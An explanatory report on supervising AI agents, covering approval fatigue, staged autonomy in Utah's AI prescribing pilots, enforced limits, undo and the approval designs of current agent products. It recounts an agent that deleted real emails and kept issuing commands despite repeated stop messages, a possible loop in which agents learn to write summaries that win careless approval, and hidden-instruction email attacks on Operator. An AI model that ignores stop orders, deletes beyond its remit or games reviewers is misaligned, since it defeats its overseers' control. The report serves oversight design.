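Anthropic concluded that automated review should be the norm. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and its *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in recent versions generally. But Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production (live) systems.

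Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks every tool call when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

The advice to give people the most dangerous commands seems to conflict with the finding that people catch 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands and the automated reviewer catches 89%. It could make sense if people review better when they have chosen to do it, know the system and expect trouble. The Gusto engineer probably does pay more attention than someone clicking through a vendor's coding exercise. But Anthropic's study didn't test whether people review better under those conditions, so the benefit of human review where the stakes are highest is still an assumption.

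Mitchell and colleagues draw a very different lesson from people's poor performance, arguing that present designs wear down the people supposed to supervise agents. These supervisors lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned. They also get more information than anyone can read, and approving becomes routine.

They also worry about a feedback loop. If developers train agents on approvals as a sign of good work, a tired reviewer's careless click rewards the agent. Over time, agents might learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim and approve. This risk is plausible, but they raise it only as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

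Their remedy is to rebuild the work around human attention. They propose measures of several kinds:

- *Friction at important moments.* People write down their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- *Fewer and better-organised decisions.* The agent works within fixed limits, finishes a sensible unit of work and shows all the changes together. Software checks whatever doesn't need judgement.
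- *Tests of the reviewer.* The organisation plants known errors, called canaries, and tracks whether people read faster, disagree less or stop opening the evidence. A missed canary can lead to a break, a change of task or more training.
- *Practice.* People regularly do the job without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- *Breaks, shifts and rotation.* Nobody supervises for too long, and several people share long or high-stakes tasks.
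- *Suitable roles.* Reviewers understand the subject, don't personally benefit when an action goes ahead, and don't have output targets that punish careful checking.

Most of these measures are sensible, and canaries are easy enough for almost anyone to try. But this is a position paper that draws on research into automation and human attention, and it doesn't test whether the measures improve the supervision of agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to satisfy the measurements. Some of the measures also won't suit a shop with one owner, which can't rotate its reviewers or separate their roles.

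Mitchell and colleagues, like Anthropic, want automated checks and limits on what agents may do. The two sides disagree more about how to respond when people approve nearly everything. Anthropic takes people out of routine approvals, while Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the approvals and the reviewer's job.

The study with 1,053 testers tested only one design, in which people who were busy coding had to judge a command. That design worked badly, but the study can't settle whether people would do well with a better one. No experiment has shown that friction, breaks or rotation would bring people anywhere near 89%. For commands that are dangerous in ways a general rule can describe, the case for automated review is currently much stronger.

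*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining requests are the ones that matter. The finding comes from a simulation that assumed each request makes the next approval more likely.

### Why people did better in Yan's study

When Yan had people approve or block each action of a simulated assistant, they blocked about 60% of overreach while allowing 94% of necessary actions. That is more than four times the rate of blocked overreach in Anthropic's study. If we knew why they did so much better, we'd have a good idea of what to change in real products.

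One possible reason is that Yan's requests described each action in everyday language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. Anthropic's testers instead had to recognise the danger in a command, as users of most products do.

Overreach was also frequent, at 7 of Yan's 18 requests, so participants soon had reason to look closely at the next one. Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command in a session that could include more than 50 other requests. After approving 50 harmless commands, a person reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too.

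The small number of requests probably helped, but it can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in their sessions, before they had seen many requests.

The studies differ in other ways. Yan's participants only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers had coding to finish. Yan had also asked participants beforehand whether they would allow similar actions, which may have made them more alert. And deciding whether an assistant should read your private messages takes no technical knowledge.

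An experiment could separate the first three causes by having everyone judge the same bad action at the end of a session. Before that, the researchers would randomly vary:

- the wording of all the requests, either raw commands or plain descriptions of their effects
- the share of earlier requests that are bad, either none or a third
- the number of earlier requests, either 6 or 60

Combining these gives eight groups. Everyone would do the same coding task and, shortly before the end, judge the same harmless action. This would show whether a group catches more bad actions only because it refuses more actions overall. With 120 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 30%. The experiment would need 960 people, fewer than Anthropic hired. A second experiment could compare people who only supervise with people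 who also have their own work to finish.

If plain wording made the biggest difference, products should describe effects instead of showing commands, which is a fairly easy change. If the share of bad requests mattered most, filtering out harmless requests would help even when people aren't tired, because more of the remaining requests would deserve refusal. If the number of requests mattered most, that would support the breaks and rotation that Mitchell and colleagues propose. The causes might also interact. For example, plain wording could work well for the first 6 requests but hardly at all after 60, once people have stopped reading.

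The researchers should give the same final action to an automated reviewer. If it caught bad actions far more often than any of the eight groups, it would be hard to justify having people approve routine actions. People's time would be better spent telling the agent what it may change and judging its plans.

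## Letting an agent act without prior approval

If the shop owner stops approving the assistant's orders, a mistaken order for 40 boxes of candles will go out unless something else prevents it. Before giving up approval, the owner needs evidence that the assistant rarely makes such mistakes. The owner also needs ways to keep any mistakes small, because evidence can't rule them out completely.

### Loosening control in stages

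One way to get the evidence is to require approval for every action at first, count the errors, and loosen control step by step. Utah has approved a pilot that takes this approach, in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's description of the stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them a little differently:

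| Stage | Patients | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | A physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Two physicians do this independently |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a sample every week | A physician reviews 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

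Both accounts of stage 2 may be true, since daily reviews would satisfy a promise of "at least weekly". But with weekly reviews, a patient with the wrong cream could use it for seven days before anybody notices, compared with about a day if a physician reviews daily.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The company also can't loosen the safety protocol by itself, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change.

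An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system may renew that class by itself, and after that about 10% are checked at random. Counting each class separately is sensible, since a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of how the system will handle antidepressants. The shop owner could also count orders and emails separately.

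Progress through the stages can be slow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. With an error rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%, so a system with a higher error rate than this would rarely get through 100 cases without a mistake. This makes 3% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For *n* cases without an error, the bound is

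*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound | Errors this would allow in the next 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may well be much lower than the bound, but the record can't show that. One error in the first 100 cases raises the bound to about 4.7%.

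These figures assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the bounds double, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. Utah's targets have a related weakness, because a physician who approves everything without reading it produces 100% agreement and helps the system reach the next stage. Having two physicians review each case independently makes this less likely. Planting a few wrong prescriptions among the real ones, and blocking them from being sent, would show whether the physicians are checking.

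A group of 100 patients is also small for testing a 95% agreement target. A system whose prescriptions physicians would reject 7% of the time has about a 29% chance of meeting it. The target of no serious adverse events probably rules out even less, since acne creams seldom cause serious harm even when wrongly chosen. That low risk is a good reason to start with acne, but it makes the absence of serious harm weak evidence of good prescribing.

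In stage 3, the physician sees few of the remaining errors. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 are wrong. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the 5. Reviewing every reported side effect should find more of the harmful errors, if patients report their side effects.

Some harms appear only after the trial has ended. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot partly because patients who keep renewing a drug without a proper assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Nobody would report that as an incident, so three months without reported incidents would not rule it out. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for human review. But the AI can refer only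 the cases it recognises, and a patient who feels fine on an outdated drug has no reason to ask for review.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to the staged design itself, because review by a physician becomes episodic instead of continuous. The stages are meant to reduce review in this way, but the objection is strongest if review never becomes stricter again. A sensible plan would return to having a physician approve every case after a serious error, a change of model or a drop in agreement.

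For the shop, we can combine the bound with the earlier formula for deciding when to ask. If a wrong order loses $50, the owner catches 60% of mistakes and each request costs $0.50, approval is worth its cost only if more than about 1.7% of orders are wrong. At that catch rate, the owner would need to check about 300 orders in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1.7%. A small shop might need years to place that many orders, so the owner would probably rely on limits instead and accept a less certain estimate.

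### The inbox that was too large

A clean record is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in cases unlike those in it. Meta researcher Summer Yue's agent behaved well on a small test inbox, then deleted emails from a real one. The agent lost its instruction once its memory was full, and no number of successes on the test inbox could have revealed this flaw because that inbox never filled the memory. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and admitted she had become overconfident.

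A better test would have used a copy of the full inbox and a delete tool that only recorded what it would have deleted. Similarly, the shop owner should test the assistant on a December week with ten times the usual emails before relying on its performance in March.

In Yue's screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, at 6:01 told it not to do that, then told it to stop, and at 6:03 wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on issuing commands. Fortune (2026) reported that the post about this had close to 10 million views by early March.

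Yue's instruction to wait and the messages telling the agent to stop shared a weakness. Both were text for the model to read, and neither changed what its tools could do. An agent may not read a new message until it has finished its current run. If it does read the message, it still has to interpret it correctly and give it priority over the task. An instruction makes a bad action less likely, but it doesn't limit how much damage the action could do.

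### Limits that hold when the model fails

An enforced limit works outside the model. Another program checks each action the agent requests and refuses any that break a rule, whatever the model has read, forgotten or decided. A safeguard is of this kind if it would still hold when the model tried to do the exact opposite of its instructions. If Yue's agent had been able only to read emails, it could have drawn up the same terrible list, but it could not have moved or deleted any emails.

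The owner could set several such limits, each of which leaves something uncovered:

| Limit | How it works in the shop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The bank refuses payments above a daily total | Bad purchases within the total |
| Permitted recipients | The email program sends only to suppliers on a list | A wrong message to a supplier on the list |
| Restricted account | The assistant has its own login, which can correct stock figures but not delete the list | Wrong corrections |
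| Maximum speed | The ordering tool accepts two orders an hour | A mistake repeated slowly |

A limit on how fast an agent can act is easy to overlook because it forbids no particular action, but it reduces the damage from a repeated mistake. That damage is roughly the number of actions per hour, times the loss from each, times the hours until someone stops the agent. A limit of 20 deletions an hour would have let Yue's agent delete a few newsletters and given Yue plenty of time to reach the computer and stop it.

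The agent must not be able to change its own limits. A spending cap doesn't work if the agent can raise it by logging in to the bank's website with the owner's password. The limit also has to cover every way the agent could take the restricted action, including typed commands. Restricting the account the agent uses is usually safest, because that applies to all its tools at once.

The Utah pilots depend on limits like these as much as on their stages. Nolla's system can only choose from treatments approved in advance, and it offers no oral medicines. The rule that it doesn't treat severe acne is probably weaker, since someone or something has to judge the severity from the pictures and answers. Doctronic's system has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. An outside security test found potential weaknesses when people deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the state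 considers harm to typical users unlikely because of the safeguards. People trying to obtain opioids aren't typical users, so it matters that the hard stops don't depend on the AI's judgement.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's study of tool calls by its customers' agents, estimates that about 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because the Claude model that classified the calls often overestimated human involvement. The figure also doesn't separate limits that software enforces from approval requests that a tired person accepts without checking.

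### Time to notice, and a way to stop

If an action is held for a set time before it takes effect, a person can cancel it, which is easier than undoing it later. But the hold has to be long enough for how often that person checks. Suppose the owner looks at the phone every two hours. If the software holds each order for ten minutes, the owner has about an 8% chance of seeing the notice in time. An owner who recognizes 60% of the bad orders they review would then stop about 5% of all bad orders. With a two-hour hold, the owner would see every notice in time and stop 60%.

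A two-hour hold is fine for candles, and the owner could have it run only while the shop is open. But it is too long for a reply to a customer standing outside a locked door. For such messages, limiting what the assistant may write does more good than delaying them.

Alerts should cover only unusual actions, or the owner will soon ignore them all. Useful triggers for the shop include an order ten times the usual size, a first message to a new address, and 20 deletions in a minute. Software outside the agent should send the alerts through a channel the agent can't access. If the agent manages the owner's inbox, for example, it might archive an alert sent by email.

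Yue could see the agent's commands in the chat as it ran them, but had no stop that worked from a phone. A reliable stop takes away the agent's access to its tools instead of asking it to behave differently. For an email account, the owner can often do this from any device by opening the account's security settings and withdrawing the program's permission to connect. The stop should also cancel held and scheduled actions, or the monthly candle order may go out long after everyone thinks the assistant has been switched off.

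Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause problems. If the assistant is stopped after sending an order but before recording it, it may order the same candles again when the owner restarts it. An automated lamp seller could recover from this, but a hospital system that stopped between cancelling one drug and prescribing another might leave a patient with neither. Whoever sets up the stop should test it in the middle of a task, when nothing depends on the result, and check what state it leaves things in.

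The owner needs a log to find out what the agent did. For each action, the log should record the time, the instruction the agent was working on, the exact request and the result, the earlier state of whatever changed, the rule that allowed the action, and the version of the model. The tools should write these entries because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. If the owner discovers that the agent misread a price list, they can search the log for everything else it did with that list. They can also count the errors in the log to help decide when to loosen control. The log will contain customers' names and private messages, so the owner should delete old entries and restrict who can read it.

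### Undo, compensation and effects that nobody can recall

People often describe an action as reversible when they only mean that something can be done about it afterwards. For an agent without prior approval, it's worth separating three outcomes:

| What the assistant did | What the owner can do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote a stock figure | Restore the saved one | True undo |
| Moved an email to the trash | Move it back before the email service deletes it for good | True undo, for a limited time |
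| Ordered 40 boxes | Return 36 and pay a fee | Compensation |
| Charged a customer twice | Refund the second payment and apologise | Compensation |
| Sent the customer list to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it | Beyond recall |

Compensating someone for an action doesn't undo it. If a second charge empties a customer's account and their rent payment fails, a refund returns the money but doesn't repair the failed payment. An acne prescription can pass through all three outcomes within days. The company can cancel it before the pharmacy fills it and refund the patient after that, but once a rash has appeared, the company can only treat it.

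An agent's deletions can be undone if its delete tool moves emails to the trash instead of erasing them. Yue's agent described its actions as trashing emails, so some may have been recoverable. Replacing permanent deletion with a trash folder is among the easiest protections an organisation can add, and it works even when nobody notices the mistake for a week.

Research on undo for agents builds largely on ideas from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas*, long operations made of smaller steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. To undo a candle order, it would correct the stock list, then ask for the refund, then cancel the order. This suggests that an agent should leave anything nobody can undo until after all the steps that might fail.

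Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply this to language models in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to judge the code beforehand, so their system lets the model act and then offers an undo. When an action can't be undone, the system limits what it can affect. *Stratus* (2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud services and reverses their changes if the service ends up worse than before. YoloFS, the file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files, follows the same approach.

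All of these work best inside systems that one organisation controls. Software can save and compare the states of files and cloud services, but it can't do this with a supplier's opinion of the shop. Automatic undo also depends on detecting that something is wrong. *Stratus* can detect a broken service, but ordering too many candles doesn't break anything. Undo tools can also cause errors of their own. If the assistant can issue refunds to correct its mistakes, it can also issue them wrongly, so refunds need a cap too.

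### What experienced users do instead of approving

The best evidence on how people supervise agents after they stop approving each action comes from the same Anthropic study. Experienced users of Claude Code approved everything automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in.

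That interpretation is plausible, but the two trends may come from different sessions. Some experienced users may approve everything without watching, while others approve each step and interrupt often. Experienced users also take on harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users seem to have been paying attention to the work. But we can't tell from these figures how many harmful actions users missed, since the study had no planted errors and no count of the damage.

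Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% asked for approval before an action. These questions are helpful, but they can't serve as a limit on what an agent does, because an agent can be confidently wrong.

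Across Anthropic's customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people are less involved in the tasks that are hardest to get right. The longest 0.1% of Claude's turns, the stretches of work between starting and stopping, lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months before, although the median was still about 45 seconds. In a later Anthropic study, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, and few people can watch a screen attentively for that long.

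These figures come from before August 2026, when automated review became the default for many users, so the habits have probably changed since. They also come mostly from programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower where checking an output takes the same expertise as producing it, as in law or medicine. The shop is in between, because the owner can see at a glance that 40 boxes is too many but may need a lawyer to judge a supplier's new contract.

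### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no influence on what a program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that risks to people grow with each level because giving up control leaves users fewer opportunities to prevent harm. The highest level leaves users no such opportunities, and they think no benefit justifies it.

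Part of their case is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews prepared for take-off before people checked the report against other warning systems and found no sign of an attack. No existing rule covered that fault, and people noticed it because they could ask whether the report made sense.

Anthropic cites this argument in its study but recommends something different. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from fewer such requirements. Still, people who approve one command after another perform poorly, which supports Anthropic's position on this point.

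The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues object to agents without any human control, and approving each action is only one form of control. An owner who lets an assistant place orders without approval still controls it in most important ways if the account holds only $500, the assistant can buy only from permitted suppliers, and the owner can stop it.

Risk rises with autonomy if everything else stays the same, which is rare. An assistant that can spend from a $500 account without asking can do less damage than one that asks before every payment but can empty the main account, if the owner approves the requests without reading them. Shneiderman's separate axes for automation and control fit this case better than a single scale of autonomy does.

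Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger argument about dangers that nobody foresaw. Spending caps and lists of recipients prevent only the kinds of harm that somebody anticipated, and a clean record covers only the kinds of case that have already occurred. A person may notice a danger that these safeguards miss. But the people who recognised the false missile alarm had other instruments to compare it with, a few minutes to do so and good reason to doubt it. Someone approving the fiftieth command of the afternoon has none of these, so the example supports keeping people who can investigate and stop an agent much more than asking them to approve each step.

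The argument against full autonomy also applies to some products already in use. Programming agents routinely write and run new code, and many users turn off their permission checks. If such an agent runs on a computer that holds the only copy of a company's data and the passwords to its other systems, the owner has very little control left. Whether or not the agent counts as fully autonomous, it should run on a separate computer, with a copy of the data and its own account.

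## Messages and purchases in current products

Agents that send emails and pay for things are now ordinary consumer products. Their makers combine approval requests, automated review and fixed limits in different ways, so the same candle order might wait for the owner's fingerprint in one product and be sent without the owner seeing it in another. Oversight also depends a lot on whether the agent orders by writing to the supplier or by paying on a website.

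### How OpenAI began with Operator

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It then added three safeguards:

- *Confirmation.* Operator was supposed to ask before finishing anything that changed the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase.
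- *Watch mode.* On sensitive sites such as email services, the software paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- *Refusal.* OpenAI trained Operator to decline some tasks altogether, including bank transactions, stock trades and high-stakes decisions.

Before adding these safeguards, OpenAI gave Operator 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two mistaken removals of labels from many emails at once, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. Only the food order involved spending money. With so few tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

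OpenAI also tested Operator on 607 tasks and found that it asked for confirmation when it should 92% of the time on average. OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but that seems optimistic. If Operator asks for confirmation of 92% of risky actions, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked to confirm to achieve a 90% reduction. If they caught 60%, they would stop only about 55% of all mistakes.

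In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model. OpenAI (2025) reports that this version asked for confirmation in 94% of the same test cases, including every financial transaction. The failures therefore all involved other kinds of action, which under OpenAI's policy include sending emails and deleting calendar events.

Asking and refusing were behaviours OpenAI had trained into the model, so they failed whenever the model misjudged the situation. In tests, the original Operator refused the highest-risk tasks 94% of the time, which is too low for a rule meant to be absolute. Watch mode was more reliable because the software enforced it, but a user who has to watch an agent sort emails saves little effort by delegating the task.

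### Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, keep working after the user leaves, unlike agents in watch mode, and ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Each Dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, and users can link it to any of more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for its more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they became available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December and are now on by default for large organisations on the Enterprise plan.

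A Dot looks through the user's connected apps for ways to help when the user isn't working with it. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this background research uses read-only tools. One early tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. In a similar example from OpenAI, a Dot finds a price cut on a recently bought TV, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

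A Dot is therefore an advisory system while it searches and a direct-acting one once it has permission to act. If its background tools really can't write anything, that restriction protects the user even when the Dot misjudges what would be helpful. It protects privacy less, because a Dot looking for forgotten invoices has to read a lot of private email.

Users can also set Custom Rules for what a Dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Automated checks like this one now handle many of the actions that Operator would have asked users about.

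Payments have stricter controls than messages. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes how agents can pay without access to the user's card details, with a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The Wallet then pays with a token, a substitute for the card number.

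This is an improvement on Operator, which had to recognise that a purchase needed confirmation. A Dot that pays through the Wallet can't skip the check. But a fingerprint only proves who approved the purchase, and an owner can approve 40 boxes of candles as carelessly with a fingerprint as with a click.

The check also covers only payments made through the Wallet. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites with a password manager. If the candle maker's website already stores the shop's card, an order there might bypass the Wallet, and the owner would depend on the Dot's other approval rules.

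OpenAI expects the present arrangement to change as users delegate more over time, according to Steele. Steele also notes that some retailers ban agents from their sites. For now the Wallet is limited to the United States, where OpenAI extended it from Pro to Plus subscribers in December.

### What ChatGPT users can allow in advance

For other connected apps, such as email and calendars, ChatGPT users choose how much to approve. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, though not every account or app offers them all:

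| Setting | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Doesn't ask if the risk is low | Doesn't ask if the risk is low, and may ask about or refuse the rest |
| Allow all actions | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |

The usual account-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", but the option may be available for an individual app or connected account. OpenAI warns that this setting carries elevated risk.

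"Allow low-risk actions" is convenient, but users don't decide what counts as low risk. OpenAI says that sending a message, deleting a record and making a purchase can require additional review, but doesn't promise that they always will. An owner who wants to see every email to a supplier can choose "Allow read actions" for the email account instead.

Users can also change their permissions when answering an approval request. Besides refusing or allowing the action once, they may be able to choose "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow", both of which approve the current action and grant permission for later ones. "Always allow" isn't available for actions that need additional safety review, or for members of organisation-managed workspaces.

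Settings can differ between two accounts in the same app, so the shop owner could give the assistant its own email address for suppliers, with broad permissions, and keep the main account on "Always ask". To withdraw ChatGPT's access to an account, the owner has to disconnect that account, because returning to a stricter setting leaves the access in place.

OpenAI lets eligible users set up a task that starts automatically whenever a new email arrives, and they can limit it to certain senders or subjects. If a shop sets no such limit, any stranger could start its task by sending an email with hidden instructions. In OpenAI's May 2025 test, 20% of such attacks succeeded against Operator's model without the separate program that watches for them. A task that handles orders should therefore respond only to known suppliers, though an attacker could still hack a supplier's account.

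### Agents that a workplace shares

In a workplace, the person who decides what needs approval is often not the person who uses the agent. OpenAI's workspace agents can run on a schedule, use a company's apps and answer requests in Slack. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), actions that change something need human approval by default, but an agent's builder can alter this. A colleague who asks the agent to email a client may not know that its builder turned off approval requests.

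Administrators can prevent some of the damage by switching off actions for the whole organisation or restricting the details an action may contain. Some apps, for example, may let them allow emails only to the company's own addresses. The spending controls cap only the credits an organisation uses to run its agents, so they don't limit what the agents buy.

The organisation also gets logs that nobody can alter, covering each run and each call to a connected app. OpenAI aims to have 99% of events in the log within 30 minutes. That is soon enough to investigate a mistaken email, but often too late to stop the client from reading it. OpenAI advises administrators to decide how to handle approval, rollback and incidents before they let many people use agents that can change outside systems.

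### How Grok Bot and Mistral's Work compare

xAI's Grok Bot relies mainly on an automated reviewer. According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, most actions run without a question, and the user gets an approval request only if the reviewer or one of the user's own rules calls for it. Work, an agent from the French company Mistral, asks much more often. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says that it stops before anything that creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system. In late 2026 the three companies' products handled the main kinds of action like this:

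| | ChatGPT | Grok Bot | Mistral's Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | Depends on the user's permission setting | Sends an email requested in chat once the reviewer allows it, but keeps emails from background work as drafts | Asks, unless the user has allowed that function |
| Buying | Requires a security check for each purchase through the Wallet | Pays with a saved card without separate approval each time | Has no separate rule for purchases |
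| Deleting | Depends on the setting, and may need extra review | Asks if the reviewer or a rule calls for it | Asks, unless the user has allowed that function |
| Standing permission | "Always allow" for some personal accounts | Up to 20 "allow" rules and 20 "ask first" rules | "Always allow" for a single function |

Grok Bot can immediately send an email that the user requests in chat, but an email prompted by a scheduled routine or an incoming message waits until the user presses "Send". This makes sense because a user who has just requested an email expects it and probably remembers what it should say. The rule applies to emails from the Bot's own address, so it doesn't necessarily cover a connected Gmail account.

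Payments have looser controls. Grok Bot can pay at checkout with a card saved in its vault without asking for approval each time, and it can see the card's number and security code when it works in the Grok Bot app. xAI recommends requiring approval for purchases, but users who want to approve every payment must not save their card. Using a card with a low limit would also be a sensible precaution.

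Users can write their own rules in ordinary words, such as "ask first before sending any external email". If an "allow" rule and an "ask first" rule both match, the Bot asks. Switching off the automated reviewer also switches off these rules, so an owner who does this to avoid frequent interruptions will no longer be asked before the Bot emails a supplier, though they may still want that check.

The three products also differ in what a standing permission covers. Mistral's users grant permission for one function of a connected app at a time, so they can let Work search for records but not delete them. These permissions are clear, but permission to send email covers both routine replies and emails that accept contracts. Grok Bot's rules can separate the two, but only if its reviewer, a model, correctly identifies which emails accept contracts.

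If the user doesn't respond, Grok Bot does nothing. A request from background work expires after 30 minutes, while one from a chat stays open until the user answers it, sends another message or changes the reviewer's settings. The 30-minute limit is safe for most orders but inconvenient for a user who checks the phone every two hours, because most requests would have expired by then.

Stopping an action already under way is less certain. Mistral warns that its stop button may not work in time, and that users should treat an action as done once it has reached the other system. Work also lists its steps as it takes them but doesn't offer a plan to approve beforehand, so a user might see "email the candle maker" only as the message is being sent.

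### Why a message needs different protection from a payment

ChatGPT's Wallet requires a person's approval for every payment. None of the three products requires approval for every message, although Grok Bot always holds some emails, such as forwards, until the user agrees. Operator's results were similar, with perfect confirmation for financial transactions but some failures for other actions. Stricter control of payments is understandable because people worry about losing money, but a wrong message can be harder to correct than a wrong payment.

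A card payment has a definite amount, which the owner can cap in advance. The seller has usually agreed to accept payments and often accepts returns, and the card company has a procedure for disputes. OpenAI says the Wallet preserves existing card protections for eligible disputes. These protections don't guarantee a refund, and the fingerprint check that helps prevent theft may also make it harder to argue that nobody authorised the purchase.

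A shop's AI assistant can send messages to people who never agreed to deal with it. If a message contains another customer's address, the shop can't undo the disclosure. A correction may prevent further harm, but the recipient has to believe it and may already have acted on the first message. Even an email that costs nothing to send could cause a large loss, for example by accusing a loyal supplier of fraud.

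A shop sends far more emails than payments, and most of them are harmless, so requiring a fingerprint scan for each would soon cause approval fatigue. It makes sense to require approval only for emails that commit the shop to something, go to new recipients, or include attachments.

The distinction between messages and purchases doesn't hold when a message places an order. Small shops often order by email and pay an invoice weeks later. If the assistant writes "please send 40 boxes", the candle maker may start packing before any payment system is involved. A spending cap might later block the payment, but by then the shop could already owe the money. Every order therefore needs the same safeguards as a purchase, even if the agent places it with an email tool.

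### What a buyer signs under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to give sellers and banks evidence of what a buyer allowed an agent to do. Sellers, banks and makers of agents can all use it, so it isn't tied to one assistant. It relies on digital signatures, in which the buyer's device adds a code to a document that only that device can produce. The code stops matching if anyone later changes the document.

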